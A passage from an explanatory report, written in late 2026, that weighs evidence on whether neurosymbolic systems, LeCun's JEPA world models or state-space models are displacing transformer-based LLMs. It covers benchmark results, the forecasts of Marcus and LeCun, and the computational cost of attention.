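In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a tower from one place to another, one piece at a time, and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one. Take a small block on top of a large one, in the left-hand of three areas. The goal is the same tower on the right. A symbolic planner needs only one rule, which in simplified form is:

A block can be moved from X to Y if it is on X, nothing is on top of it or on Y, and it is smaller than Y. Afterwards the block is on Y, and X is free.

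(An empty area counts as larger than any block.)

At the start, the planner finds two legal moves: the small block can go to the middle or to the right. If it goes right, the large block can only go to the middle, which doesn't help. If it goes to the middle, the large block can go right and the small one can then go on top of it, which gives a plan of three moves.

One network finds the blocks in the camera images, and others, trained on demonstrations, control the arm as it picks up a block and puts it down. Moving n blocks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three blocks take seven and four take fifteen. The same rule covers every case, so the planner can solve a four-block tower without having seen one. A network that has learned only the movements for three blocks is not guaranteed to solve four.

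### The Tufts robot study

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested roughly this hybrid against π0, an open-weight VLA, in simulation at Tufts University. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. They trained the hybrid on 50 demonstrations of moving a single block and no games. It inferred the rules from those demonstrations, although people had labelled the moves. The researchers also tested a second version of π0, which they gave a perfect plan one step at a time.

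| | Hybrid | VLA alone | VLA with a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (new to all three) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus took the 95% versus 34% result as support for symbolic planning. The last column makes that doubtful. If the VLA had failed because it lacked a plan, giving it a perfect one should have helped, but it did worse.

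Judging by the single-move scores, most of the gap in the three-block game seems to come from how reliably each system picks up a block and puts it down. The game takes seven moves. If each succeeds 87% of the time, independently of the others, the whole game succeeds 0.87⁷ = 38% of the time. The same calculation gives 93% for the hybrid and 3% for the VLA with a plan. The actual results were close, at 34%, 95% and 0%, although the moves are not really independent (many of the VLA's failures came early in the game). Duggan and colleagues also blame execution errors more than bad sequencing.

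The four-block test is better evidence for symbolic planning. By the same calculation, the VLA should have won about 12% of those games, but it won none, apparently because it kept using the three-block solution. It moved the first block to the right, when the correct first move with four blocks is to the middle. The hybrid's planner worked out a new sequence of moves. But the VLA also went wrong on the first move when it was given a perfect plan, so a planner is of little use if the network cannot follow the plan.

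Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* describes systems that "could use 100 times less energy than current ones". The measured saving was about 80-fold in training and tenfold per three-block attempt, compared with one fairly small robot model on one graphics card. This has little bearing on how much energy a data centre uses to run ChatGPT. The figures also leave out the energy used in π0's original training, which would widen the gap. The standard fine-tuning script applied a conversion meant for a different kind of data, and the team left it on. They report that switching it off did not change the overall pattern.

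The hybrid does seem to need less data. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), an earlier version of the same design handled several tasks after as few as five demonstrations, while the neural systems it was compared with failed the Tower of Hanoi even after 500. But Marcus rightly called the Tufts system "purpose-built". It can stack blocks under rules, and someone would have to set it up again for a different task.

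Duggan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to plan the puzzle from pictures. It gave a perfect plan 84% of the time and an invalid one otherwise, while two small open models never produced a valid plan. The researchers concluded that such models are not reliable planners. That was fair for GPT-5, but it is a poor guide to the models available at the end of 2026, which are several generations newer and stronger.

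Other learned systems have since done well on the Tower of Hanoi. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained specifically on this kind of planning had success rates at or near 100% in most tests. In *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026), a real robot arm made 100% progress on a four-disk tower, using a model of the puzzle learned from recorded play. The robots and set-ups differ too much to rank the systems, but hybrids with explicit rules are no longer the only ones that can manage the puzzle.

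### AlexNot, a system with no network at all

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tackled these puzzles with AlexNot, a program that contains no neural network.

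AlexNot searches for the shortest program that reproduces the examples. If every blue square turns red, "recolour blue as red" is a much shorter description than a list of all the squares. A candidate program loses points for its length and for its mistakes, so a short program with a few errors can score higher than a long one that memorises every example. An evolutionary search improves the candidates, and hand-written pattern detectors provide starting points.

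AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. At that price, 120 puzzles cost less than half a cent. The contest for such systems allows $50 of computing for the same number, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the previous year's best neural entry, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which they report is higher than either scored alone.

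ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Inkling 2 Mini, small enough for a laptop, scored 49.3%. AlexNot's 13.33% comes from a different set of puzzles, so its exact gap with the three leading models is uncertain, but it is around 80 points and no choice of puzzles would close it. AlexNot solves only about one puzzle in eight, though it does so at very low cost. Case and Danger offer it as a proof of concept and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

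The same benchmark shows what symbolic search can add to a language model. IntuitionLabs' *gpt-5.2 · arc-agi-2*, a table from April 2026, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1% by itself. Inside an evolutionary search run by the company Imbue, Gemini 3.1 reached 95.1%. The 18-point gain was a good argument for hybrids at the time, but the advantage lasted about five months, until September, when GPT-6 scored 95.0% without Imbue's search.

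### What Marcus predicted

Marcus's most famous claim is the title of his March 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In the text, he wrote more cautiously that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and was perhaps approaching a point of diminishing returns. Those hedged claims are hard to disprove, but the unhedged title was wrong on any ordinary reading, because deep-learning systems have improved enormously since.

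Many of the failures Marcus has pointed to did not last. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a critic retried one of his later examples, a request for a table of every US state. GPT-4o left out several states, but OpenAI's o1, already on sale for $20 a month, listed all fifty.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That narrower claim is still unresolved, but it is a common view. In a March 2025 survey of 475 AI specialists, cited by the Argentine news site Infobae, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

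Marcus argued in the essay that hybrids were the best way forward. He wrote that much human knowledge exists only in symbolic form, and that symbols were better at complex reasoning and easier to verify. Networks, he argued, struggled even with arithmetic and were too opaque to trust alone. His best evidence was a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. But he did not predict when hybrids would win out.

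In March 2024 Marcus made seven predictions for the year: seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, no massive advance ("no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5"), price wars, little lasting advantage for any company, no robust cure for hallucinations, modest corporate adoption and modest profits. None was about neurosymbolic AI. He later judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with OpenAI's o3 as a possible exception.

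Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, regraded the list at Marcus's request and gave it 3.25 out of 7, though he said four or even five would be arguable. He counted more than twenty models at GPT-4's level and considered the new reasoning models a massive advance. Marcus called this uncharitable because he had specifically named GPT-5 as the yardstick, and it did not appear. This is a fair objection, since traders on a prediction market in January 2024 put the chance of GPT-5 arriving that year at 76%. But the prediction of "no massive advance" deserves half credit at best, because o1 and o3 were announced that year.

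Marcus published 25 forecasts for 2025, sorted by confidence. He predicted with medium confidence that "Neurosymbolic AI will become much more prominent". This came true, at least in that the field got more attention. By November 2025, Nature was calling neurosymbolic AI the hottest buzzword in town. But the same article describes a surge in academic papers that began around 2021, so Marcus was predicting that an existing trend would continue. He also says that 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts for that year, which were mostly about what AI would fail to do, were correct.

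Marcus predicted that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI "will escalate" in 2026. He gave no measure, so almost any increase would confirm the forecast, and the year has a few weeks left. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. That forecast remains open until the end of 2027, and its outcome will depend on whose definition of AGI people accept.

None of these forecasts gives a date for neurosymbolic AI to overtake LLMs. In 2025 Marcus wrote that LLMs would remain useful "at least for the next decade", and that designs which "play nicer with symbols" might eventually thrive. So it would be wrong to list him among people whose deadline for a successor has passed, or to credit him with predicting one.

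The largest outside audit of Gary Marcus's claims, davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, covers far more than forecasts. davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and score them as of 2 March 2026. Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms. In a discussion on frontpage, a news aggregator, davegoldblatt wrote that the models marked 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. Claims that deep learning was hitting a wall did especially badly, and Marcus made more of them as the evidence against them grew.

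Readers found that nobody had checked the verdicts by hand and that the scores came with no record of the evidence behind them. davegoldblatt accepted this and agreed that the dataset was closer to a first draft than a final verdict. Readers also found that many of the "supported" claims were trivial, such as that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. Someone who makes enough claims like that will be right most of the time. The audit is useful for seeing which kinds of claim went badly, but its overall score means very little.

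### Is Claude Code neurosymbolic?

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. The release contained more than 500,000 lines, according to Infobae, and included the harness but not the model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to one file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points and argued that its if-then rules were classical symbolic AI. That would make the most impressive AI product of the day a hybrid of symbolic AI and a language model, which Marcus called a "massive vindication". He also counted AlphaFold, AlphaProof and any LLM that runs code as hybrids.

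In an online discussion of an earlier Marcus essay, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter had already objected that if a Python interpreter is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. Every LLM needs ordinary code to pick each token and feed it back in, so an even looser definition could count the original ChatGPT as neurosymbolic, in which case a prediction that neurosymbolic AI will win could not fail.

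Marcus's definition of neurosymbolic AI is too broad to settle which kind of AI is ahead. Some critics also accuse him of widening it after the fact, which seems unfair, because he already counted AlphaGo and Google Search as hybrids in 2022. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) openly describes the field as a "broad church".

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the grid puzzles, provides unusually good data on how much the harness contributes. ARC Prize tests models with a minimal harness, which is the same for all of them, and with one adapted to each company's memory features. Infobae reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79.3% with the minimal harness and 97.7% with the adapted one, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% and 99.1%. Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

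The gains of up to 37 points from the better harness are weak evidence for Marcus's view, because the harness doesn't add logic or planning. ARC Prize explains that it preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work. The network still has to work out the game. With the minimal harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, which must be due mainly to better models.

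Anthropic's experience also supports this. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes instructions and unneeded code with every new model. He said that, apart from the visual interface, most of what remains is security, permissions and automatic checks. This is roughly what Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would expect. He told Nature, in the article Scientific American reprinted, that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

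The parts that remain are still important. When OpenAI wanted a model to answer in an exact format, training alone got it to 93% on the company's test, and it reached 100% only once a program blocked any output that broke the format. A company that tells its chatbot never to refund more than $500 relies on the model to comply every time, whereas a limit in the payment software holds whatever the model writes. Marcus has argued for years that networks need this kind of guarantee from outside the network, and engineers now build their products that way.

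He is less pleased with the result than the word "vindication" suggests. In an interview published on 7 November he dismissed the additions as patches and said "we have to start from scratch". The two positions are compatible if symbols are only the first step. He described them that way in April, when he said that the first of the four parts of his programme had already happened and the rest would follow "in time".

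### Proofs that a computer can check

AI-written mathematics supports Marcus's view better than Claude Code does, because its symbolic part is a logic engine. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month that both proofs came with versions for Lean, a proof checker.

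In Lean, a proof is a text in a strict formal language. To show that two even numbers have an even sum, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, rewrites 2m + 2n as 2(m + n), and names the rule that permits each step. A small program checks every step and rejects the whole proof if one fails. A language model can hallucinate as much as it likes, but a false proof will not get through. (People must still confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.)

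Without Lean, these proofs would be long arguments from systems known to make things up, and experts would have to check them line by line. Lean also helps during training and search, because it shows immediately which attempts worked. In that respect Marcus's side has a strong claim. But proof checkers are decades old, and until recently they mostly checked proofs that people had written. The new development in 2026 was a language model good enough to write the proofs.

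These systems can therefore fairly be called neurosymbolic, but they aren't evidence that anything has overtaken LLMs, because the LLM is the part that improved. In 2022 Marcus said that symbols were easier to verify than the networks of the day and better at complex reasoning. These systems still use symbols for verification, but the network now does most of the reasoning.

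## Are world models on course to replace language models by 2030?

World models are probably not on course to replace language models by 2030. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has said since 2023 that better designs will displace LLMs within about five years, and that forecast has three years left to run. His candidate is JEPA, the kind of world model he proposed in 2022. JEPA now has some elegant mathematics behind it and good results on small tasks, but nothing built on it yet does the general work people use LLMs for.

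### How JEPA works

A JEPA learns from pairs of related observations, such as two frames of a video. Call them x and y. A neural network called the encoder, E, turns each one into a list of numbers, its representation. Another network, the predictor P, receives E(x) and has to work out E(y). If y shows the result of an action a, the predictor receives a as well. Training adjusts both networks to make this quantity small, averaged over many pairs:

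‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖² + λR

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. R is a penalty that prevents the encoder from shrinking that distance by giving every input the same representation, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose the video shows a ball rolling along a shelf. The encoder might reduce the first frame to a position of 0.2 metres and a speed of 0.4 metres per second. For a frame half a second later, the predictor would add 0.5 × 0.4 and answer 0.4 metres. The grain of the wood never comes into it, because the encoder can leave it out. (Nobody tells the network to use position and speed, and the numbers it finds for itself need not be so tidy.)

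The cheat is to give every frame the same representation, such as all zeros. The predictor is then always right and the first part of the formula is zero, but the model has learned nothing, which researchers call collapse. LeJEPA, a version introduced by LeCun and Randall Balestriero in 2025, prevents this by pushing the representations, taken over many images, towards a bell curve in every direction, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An encoder that always outputs zeros has a variance of 0, so it is heavily penalized. LeJEPA also has no predictor and compares E(x) directly with E(y), as Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) explain in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*. Versions that control robots add the predictor back.

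An LLM cannot collapse in this way because its target, the next token, comes from the text. It can also give a probability to every possible next token, since its vocabulary is a finite list. Images are much harder to list. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. LeCun made this argument in a May 2023 talk at Northeastern University, according to an attendee's notes, bitdribble's *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023). As a camera pans across a room, a model could predict that there will be people in the seats but not what their hair looks like, so it should leave such details out. The drawback is that a JEPA produces neither words nor pictures until someone adds a decoder.

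To act, a JEPA searches over imagined futures. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, write the problem as choosing actions a₁, a₂ and so on to minimize

Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

Here, s is the representation of the current state and c is a cost, such as the distance from the goal. A robot that has to push a block onto a target might draw 300 random sequences of pushes and run each one through the predictor. It keeps the few that end nearest the goal, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. Then it carries out the first few pushes, looks again, and replans.

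LeCun overstates how controllable such a system is when he says that, by construction, it can only accomplish the goals people give it. The search picks the actions that the model predicts will best achieve the goal, so if the prediction is wrong, the robot will do the wrong thing. Long tasks are also hard to plan. LeCun's example is a trip to New York, which nobody could plan as a sequence of muscle movements. A planner needs a hierarchy in which "get to New York" becomes "catch a train", then "get to the station", and so on down to each footstep. In 2023 LeCun said that no AI system could learn such a hierarchy for itself.

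### What LeCun predicted, and when it falls due

The earliest dated version of this prediction comes from a debate at New York University in March 2023. According to muhtasham, a blogger who attended the conference, LeCun predicted that nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive models, which write one token at a time as LLMs do, five years later. LeCun repeated the forecast at Northeastern in May, according to bitdribble, who also attended. The university's article, Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, quotes him calling LLMs "doomed to failure in the long-run" but doesn't report a date from him. The five-year figure therefore rests on the two attendees' accounts, which agree closely.

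Neither account ties the forecast to JEPA alone. According to muhtasham, the remedy LeCun offered at the debate was to make LLMs non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency. A language model that drafted a whole page at once and then revised it would meet that description without being a world model. Bitdribble's notes include an exception, that a planner or a chain of thought on top of an LLM could solve the problem. It is unclear whether the exception was LeCun's or the note-taker's. This matters because today's leading models all write chains of thought. Without the exception, they are still the kind of model LeCun said people would abandon, because they generate those chains one token at a time.

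The same notes list three challenges "over the next decade or so": learning to predict the world, learning to reason, and learning to plan complex actions. LeCun wanted roughly these abilities from the replacement, so he seems to have expected people to drop LLMs in half the time it would take to develop them.

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that the current kind of LLM had a shelf life of three to five years. He said that within five years nobody sensible would use one, "at least not as the central component of an AI system". AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) adds that he expected a new and far more capable paradigm to emerge within three to five years. He was more careful that April, when he told Newsweek that if his team could make JEPA work within three to five years, the result would be a much better paradigm for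 reasoning and planning. The blog page *Yann LeCun on JEPA* reproduces the passage. The unconditional statement that LLMs would be largely obsolete in five years is Newsweek's paraphrase.

| Date and place | Forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, New York University | Nobody sensible uses autoregressive models | March 2028 |
| May 2023, Northeastern | The same, because something better replaces them | May 2028 |
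| January 2025, Davos | A far more capable paradigm emerges | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| January 2025, Davos | LLMs are no longer the central component | January 2030 |
| April 2025, Newsweek | A much better paradigm, if JEPA works | April 2028 to April 2030 |

Between March 2023 and January 2025, LeCun's five-year deadline moved back 22 months, from March 2028 to January 2030. His claim also weakened, from nobody using LLMs to nobody using them as the main part of an AI system. The range he gave at Davos still starts in January 2028, so he did not entirely withdraw the original date. The press reported a five-year figure again in June 2026. If that was a new forecast, it runs to June 2031, and if it repeated the Davos one, the deadline is still January 2030.

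His general opinion has not softened much. PPC Land reported that he still called autoregressive LLMs "doomed" in a September 2025 seminar. But by July 2026, his position in Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) was that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. That could be true even if everyone is still using LLMs in 2040.

All five forecasts are still open because none of their dates has passed. The 2023 version looks very likely to fail, since it has about 15 months left and every leading general-purpose model is still an LLM. The Davos version has three years left.

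### What JEPA models can do so far

VL-JEPA, which LeCun and several future colleagues published in December 2025, answers questions about images and video. It has 1.6 billion parameters and does about as well as the best rivals with 2 billion, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, a French report, which fairly says this is no great feat. More interestingly, VL-JEPA needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, because it works on representations and turns them into words only selectively. This reduces computation for tasks such as monitoring a corridor by camera, where there is rarely anything to describe. The efficiency gain is for one kind of task, among models far smaller than the leading ones.

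The theory has moved faster. Klindt and colleagues asked whether a LeJEPA encoder recovers the variables that generate its input, such as the angles of a robot's joints, or only a scrambled version of them. They proved that it recovers the true variables, up to a rotation, if the world meets certain conditions. A rotation is harmless because it leaves distances unchanged, as turning a map does. The variables must be independent of each other, and each must follow a bell curve. Their overall statistics must stay the same from one view to the next, and each new value must be a fraction ρ of the old one plus random noise.

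The proof turns on how well a feature survives from one view to the next. Under these conditions, a feature that is a straight-line function of a true variable has a correlation of ρ between the two views. A purely quadratic feature has ρ², a cubic one ρ³, and a mixture falls in between:

correlation = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

where the weights w add up to 1. If ρ is 0.9, the straight-line feature keeps 0.9, the quadratic one 0.81 and the cubic one 0.73. Once the representations have a fixed variance, making the two encodings close is the same as making them highly correlated. Any bending of the true variables therefore makes the score worse, and the best possible encoder does not bend them at all.

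Klindt and colleagues also proved the converse. Within the broader class of worlds they studied, where the change between views need not follow a straight line, the bell curve is the only distribution for which the result always holds. A further theorem shows that planning with the recovered variables gives the same plan as planning with the real ones, as long as rotating the map doesn't change the costs. The team checked the proofs in Lean but assumed some standard background results. The theorems describe the best possible encoder with unlimited data and don't guarantee that training will find it.

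The researchers then tried a simulated robot arm with two joints, which the encoder saw only as images. They used R² to measure how well the joint angles could be recovered, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When they drew the arm's positions from a bell curve that covered all directions equally, R² reached about 0.95. When the images came from an arm that was pursuing goals, the overall R² never rose above 0.5, although a single joint reached 0.87 in one setting. The goal-directed data violated several of the theorem's conditions at once, so the experiment does not show which violation lowered R².

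This is awkward for robotics, because robots doing useful work produce goal-directed data. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting data through something like a random walk, which is easy in a simulator but less attractive with an expensive robot arm around people in a factory. A world that fails the conditions might still be learnable in practice, but there is no guarantee.

Maes, LeCun, Balestriero and colleagues published a stress test in the same month. They compared several systems on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block into place, and on a task with a cube.

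| System | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel (JEPA) | 94% | 72% |
| PLDM (JEPA-style) | 78% | 62% |
| DINO-WM (world model on a ready-made image encoder) | 92% | 86% |
| Imitation of expert examples, no world model | 75% | 84% |

LeWorldModel did best on Push-T. On the cube, plain imitation beat both JEPA systems, which counts against the idea that planning with a learned model is what robots lack.

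The robustness results were worse. In a separate Push-T test, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 50.8% to 12% when the researchers changed the agent's colour, and to 6% when they changed the background's. Colour doesn't affect how to push a block, and JEPA's main supposed strength is ignoring irrelevant detail. Prediction error was little help in identifying failed plans, since their errors were much the same as those of successful ones. Tech Times suggested that goal-directed training data might explain the brittleness, which would link the two papers. That is plausible, but neither paper tested it. These are small research models, and a larger one trained on more varied scenes might well cope better.

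The most direct comparison with LLMs came in October. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) compared models trained on text with a model trained on images by which items each represents as similar. For each item, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the text model were also among its ten nearest in the image model. A JEPA for text with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM about 660 times larger and trained on over 100 times as much text, scored 0.154.

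They attribute this to the choice of training pairs. Their JEPA trained on pairs of descriptions that had only the scene in common. An LLM in effect pairs the start of a document with its continuation, and those also share an author, a style and a choice of words, so part of its representation encodes features that have no counterpart in a photograph. With better pairs, the JEPA reached the same agreement as next-token prediction on the same texts, using 42 times fewer training samples.

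The result is striking, but it covers only one property, and 0.184 means that the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Agreement with an image model doesn't measure the ability to answer questions, and the researchers attached a language model to write captions. The LLMs they compared were also well behind those of late 2026. The theory leaves out world models that predict the effects of actions, which are the kind LeCun's forecast depends on.

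### AMI Labs and its rivals

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded the Paris-based AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. LeMagIT notes that the founders had planned to raise €500 million, and that the company had neither a product nor a research result of its own at the time.

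AMI Labs has been fairly modest about timing, given how much money it has raised. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected to take about a year, until around March 2027, to produce something applicable to real products, and the founders asked for time. The company is also working with Nabla, a healthcare company LeBrun co-founded, on simulating busy medical settings, according to VentureBeat. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, told a conference that it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article. AMI Labs's public output has been research, including the October paper, which came with code and a demonstration. LeBrun's year isn't up, so the lack of a product is not yet a missed deadline.

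LeCun took another role in January 2026 at a company working on reasoning and world models. Marcus, in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, said the company "sounds like a neurosymbolic AI company" and called LeCun's about-turn complete. Marcus overstates the change, because LeCun had been proposing a neural network combined with a search over actions since at least 2023, and a broad definition of neurosymbolic AI already covers that. A famous researcher's choice of employer is also weak evidence about what will work. One reader replied that people leaving LLMs is better evidence of LLMs' failings than of world models' merits, which seems right.

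Other companies have released more, using other designs. Fortune (2026) traces many of today's world models to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. In September 2026 World Labs, a start-up founded by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, introduced a world model that generates up to a minute of video, reconstructs real scenes in 3D and simulates them for robots. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes it as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". It predicts the visual detail that LeCun would leave out, and it is autoregressive, an approach he called doomed.

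PAN 2, an open model from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts a change in an internal representation, as a JEPA would, and then reconstructs the result as video. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), this lets people check its predictions against what happens. If world models do replace language models, the successful design may well look more like one of these models than like a JEPA, and it could still contain a transformer.

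### Can text be enough?

LeCun's best-known argument is that a child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes by the age of four, while a large LLM trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A post called *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* confirmed the arithmetic, calculating that four years of 16-hour days at 20 million bytes per second comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes. But another estimate puts the optic nerves' capacity at about a tenth of that rate, which would cut the child's lead from roughly 80-fold to 8-fold.

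The post's more serious objection is that the real information content of what a child sees is probably orders of magnitude lower. A child who looks at the same wall for a minute receives a billion bytes and learns almost nothing from most of them. JEPA is based on the same assumption, since it is designed to discard most of the signal. Text is denser in information because people have already selected what they thought was worth writing down. Children born blind are also a problem for the simple form of the argument, because they miss nearly all of those bytes and still grow up with a sound understanding of the physical world, though they have touch and movement, which LLMs lack.

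LeCun's stronger argument is that much practical knowledge is never written down. Eric Xing, who leads the institute behind PAN 2, compares learning it from text to learning to swim from a book. In a lecture quoted by Fortune in May 2026, LeCun said that language systems are "completely helpless" in the physical world, which is now an overstatement. A simulator is easier than a real kitchen, but a helpless system would not have done as well as Claude Fable 5.2 did on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Frontier LLMs also train on images as well as text, so an argument about text alone applies to them less each year.

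Balestriero and LeCun's October result also weakens the claim. Their text-only encoder matched image models more closely than any of the LLMs they tested did. Text evidently carries a good deal of information about what the world looks like, at least when someone pairs it well. They criticize next-token prediction for extracting that information inefficiently, not text for lacking it.

LeCun also argues that errors pile up. Demin, in *Objective-Driven AI*, notes down the formula from a July 2023 lecture. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability

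P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. The formula assumes that errors are independent and cannot be corrected later. A model that writes "wait, that's wrong" and starts the line again breaks both assumptions. LLMs have since written long proofs that passed Lean's step-by-step check. LeCun could reply that Lean filters out the failed attempts, and that an LLM with a checker is no longer a plain autoregressive model. That is a reasonable point, but the LLM is still the central part of that system.

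Small errors also grow in world models, because each predicted step starts from the last one. Robot planners deal with this by observing their surroundings again after a few moves, much as an LLM agent runs its program and reads the error message.

Researchers disagree about whether the remaining failures of LLMs come from the training objective itself or will shrink with better data and training. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended the potential of LLMs in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered. So far the failures have kept shrinking. That doesn't prove they will all disappear, but LeCun's forecast depends on them ceasing to shrink soon.

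### Results that would bear the forecast out

The 2023 version has the clearest test, which is whether people have largely stopped using assistants that write one token at a time by spring 2028. A more efficient kind of attention or a better chain of thought would not count.

If the Davos version is going to come true by 2030, some signs ought to be visible by early 2028. A JEPA robot controller's success rate should drop only a few points when someone repaints the background, whereas LeWorldModel lost nearly nine-tenths of its successes. The controller should learn from the data that working robots produce. It should manage a task like clearing a kitchen it has never seen, using sub-goals it learned for itself, and beat a frontier LLM given the same robot and cameras. AMI Labs should also have a product that customers pay to keep after the trial. The 2030 date will look possible if most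 of this has happened, but not if AMI Labs is still publishing only theorems and block-pushing scores.

The answer in January 2030 will depend on which part of the leading systems does the planning. Suppose someone asks an assistant to plan a house move. LeCun will have been right if a world model works out the sequence of jobs and a language model only puts it into sentences, but wrong if the language model makes the plan and uses a world model, however good, to check whether the sofa fits through the door. A single network trained on text, video and actions together would be the hardest case to judge. If it still generated its output piece by piece, as Atlas does, it would be a success for world models but would not support LeCun's forecast about autoregressive models.

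To overtake LLMs in the broad sense, a JEPA system would also have to beat the frontier models of 2030 at programming, mathematics and ordinary office work. AMI Labs says it will start with robotics, healthcare and industrial automation.

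## Have state-space models and other replacements for attention displaced the transformer?

State-space models have not displaced the transformer, but they and related designs now make up most of the layers in several strong open-weight models. They are a smaller change than JEPA, because they keep next-token prediction and change only how information moves between positions in the text. Developers mostly use them alongside attention, so it is hard to say which has won. A public wager on the question is due to be settled on January 1, 2027, and the outcome depends largely on what counts as "Transformer-like".

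### The cost of attention

A model that writes from left to right compares each token's query with the keys of that token and every earlier one, so a text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. That is 500,500 for 1,000 tokens and about 5 billion for 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The text is 100 times as long but needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. A layer usually has dozens of attention heads, which are copies of attention running side by side, and each makes all of these comparisons.

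This hardly matters for short texts, where the rest of the layer does most of the computation, and does the same amount per token at any length. In a standard layer 4,096 numbers wide, the comparisons need as much computation as everything else combined only when the text reaches about 25,000 tokens. So the case for replacing attention rests mainly on long documents, large codebases and agents that run for hours.

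Attention also takes a lot of memory, because the model has to store the keys and values of every earlier token. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts this at roughly 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and a million tokens of text. It also cites a proof that the computation attention requires must grow quadratically with the length of the text, unless a foundational conjecture in complexity theory is false. If the conjecture is true, a model can avoid quadratic growth only by computing something other than full attention.

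### A summary of fixed size

A state-space model updates its running summary, h, at each token. In its simplest form,

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ xₜ

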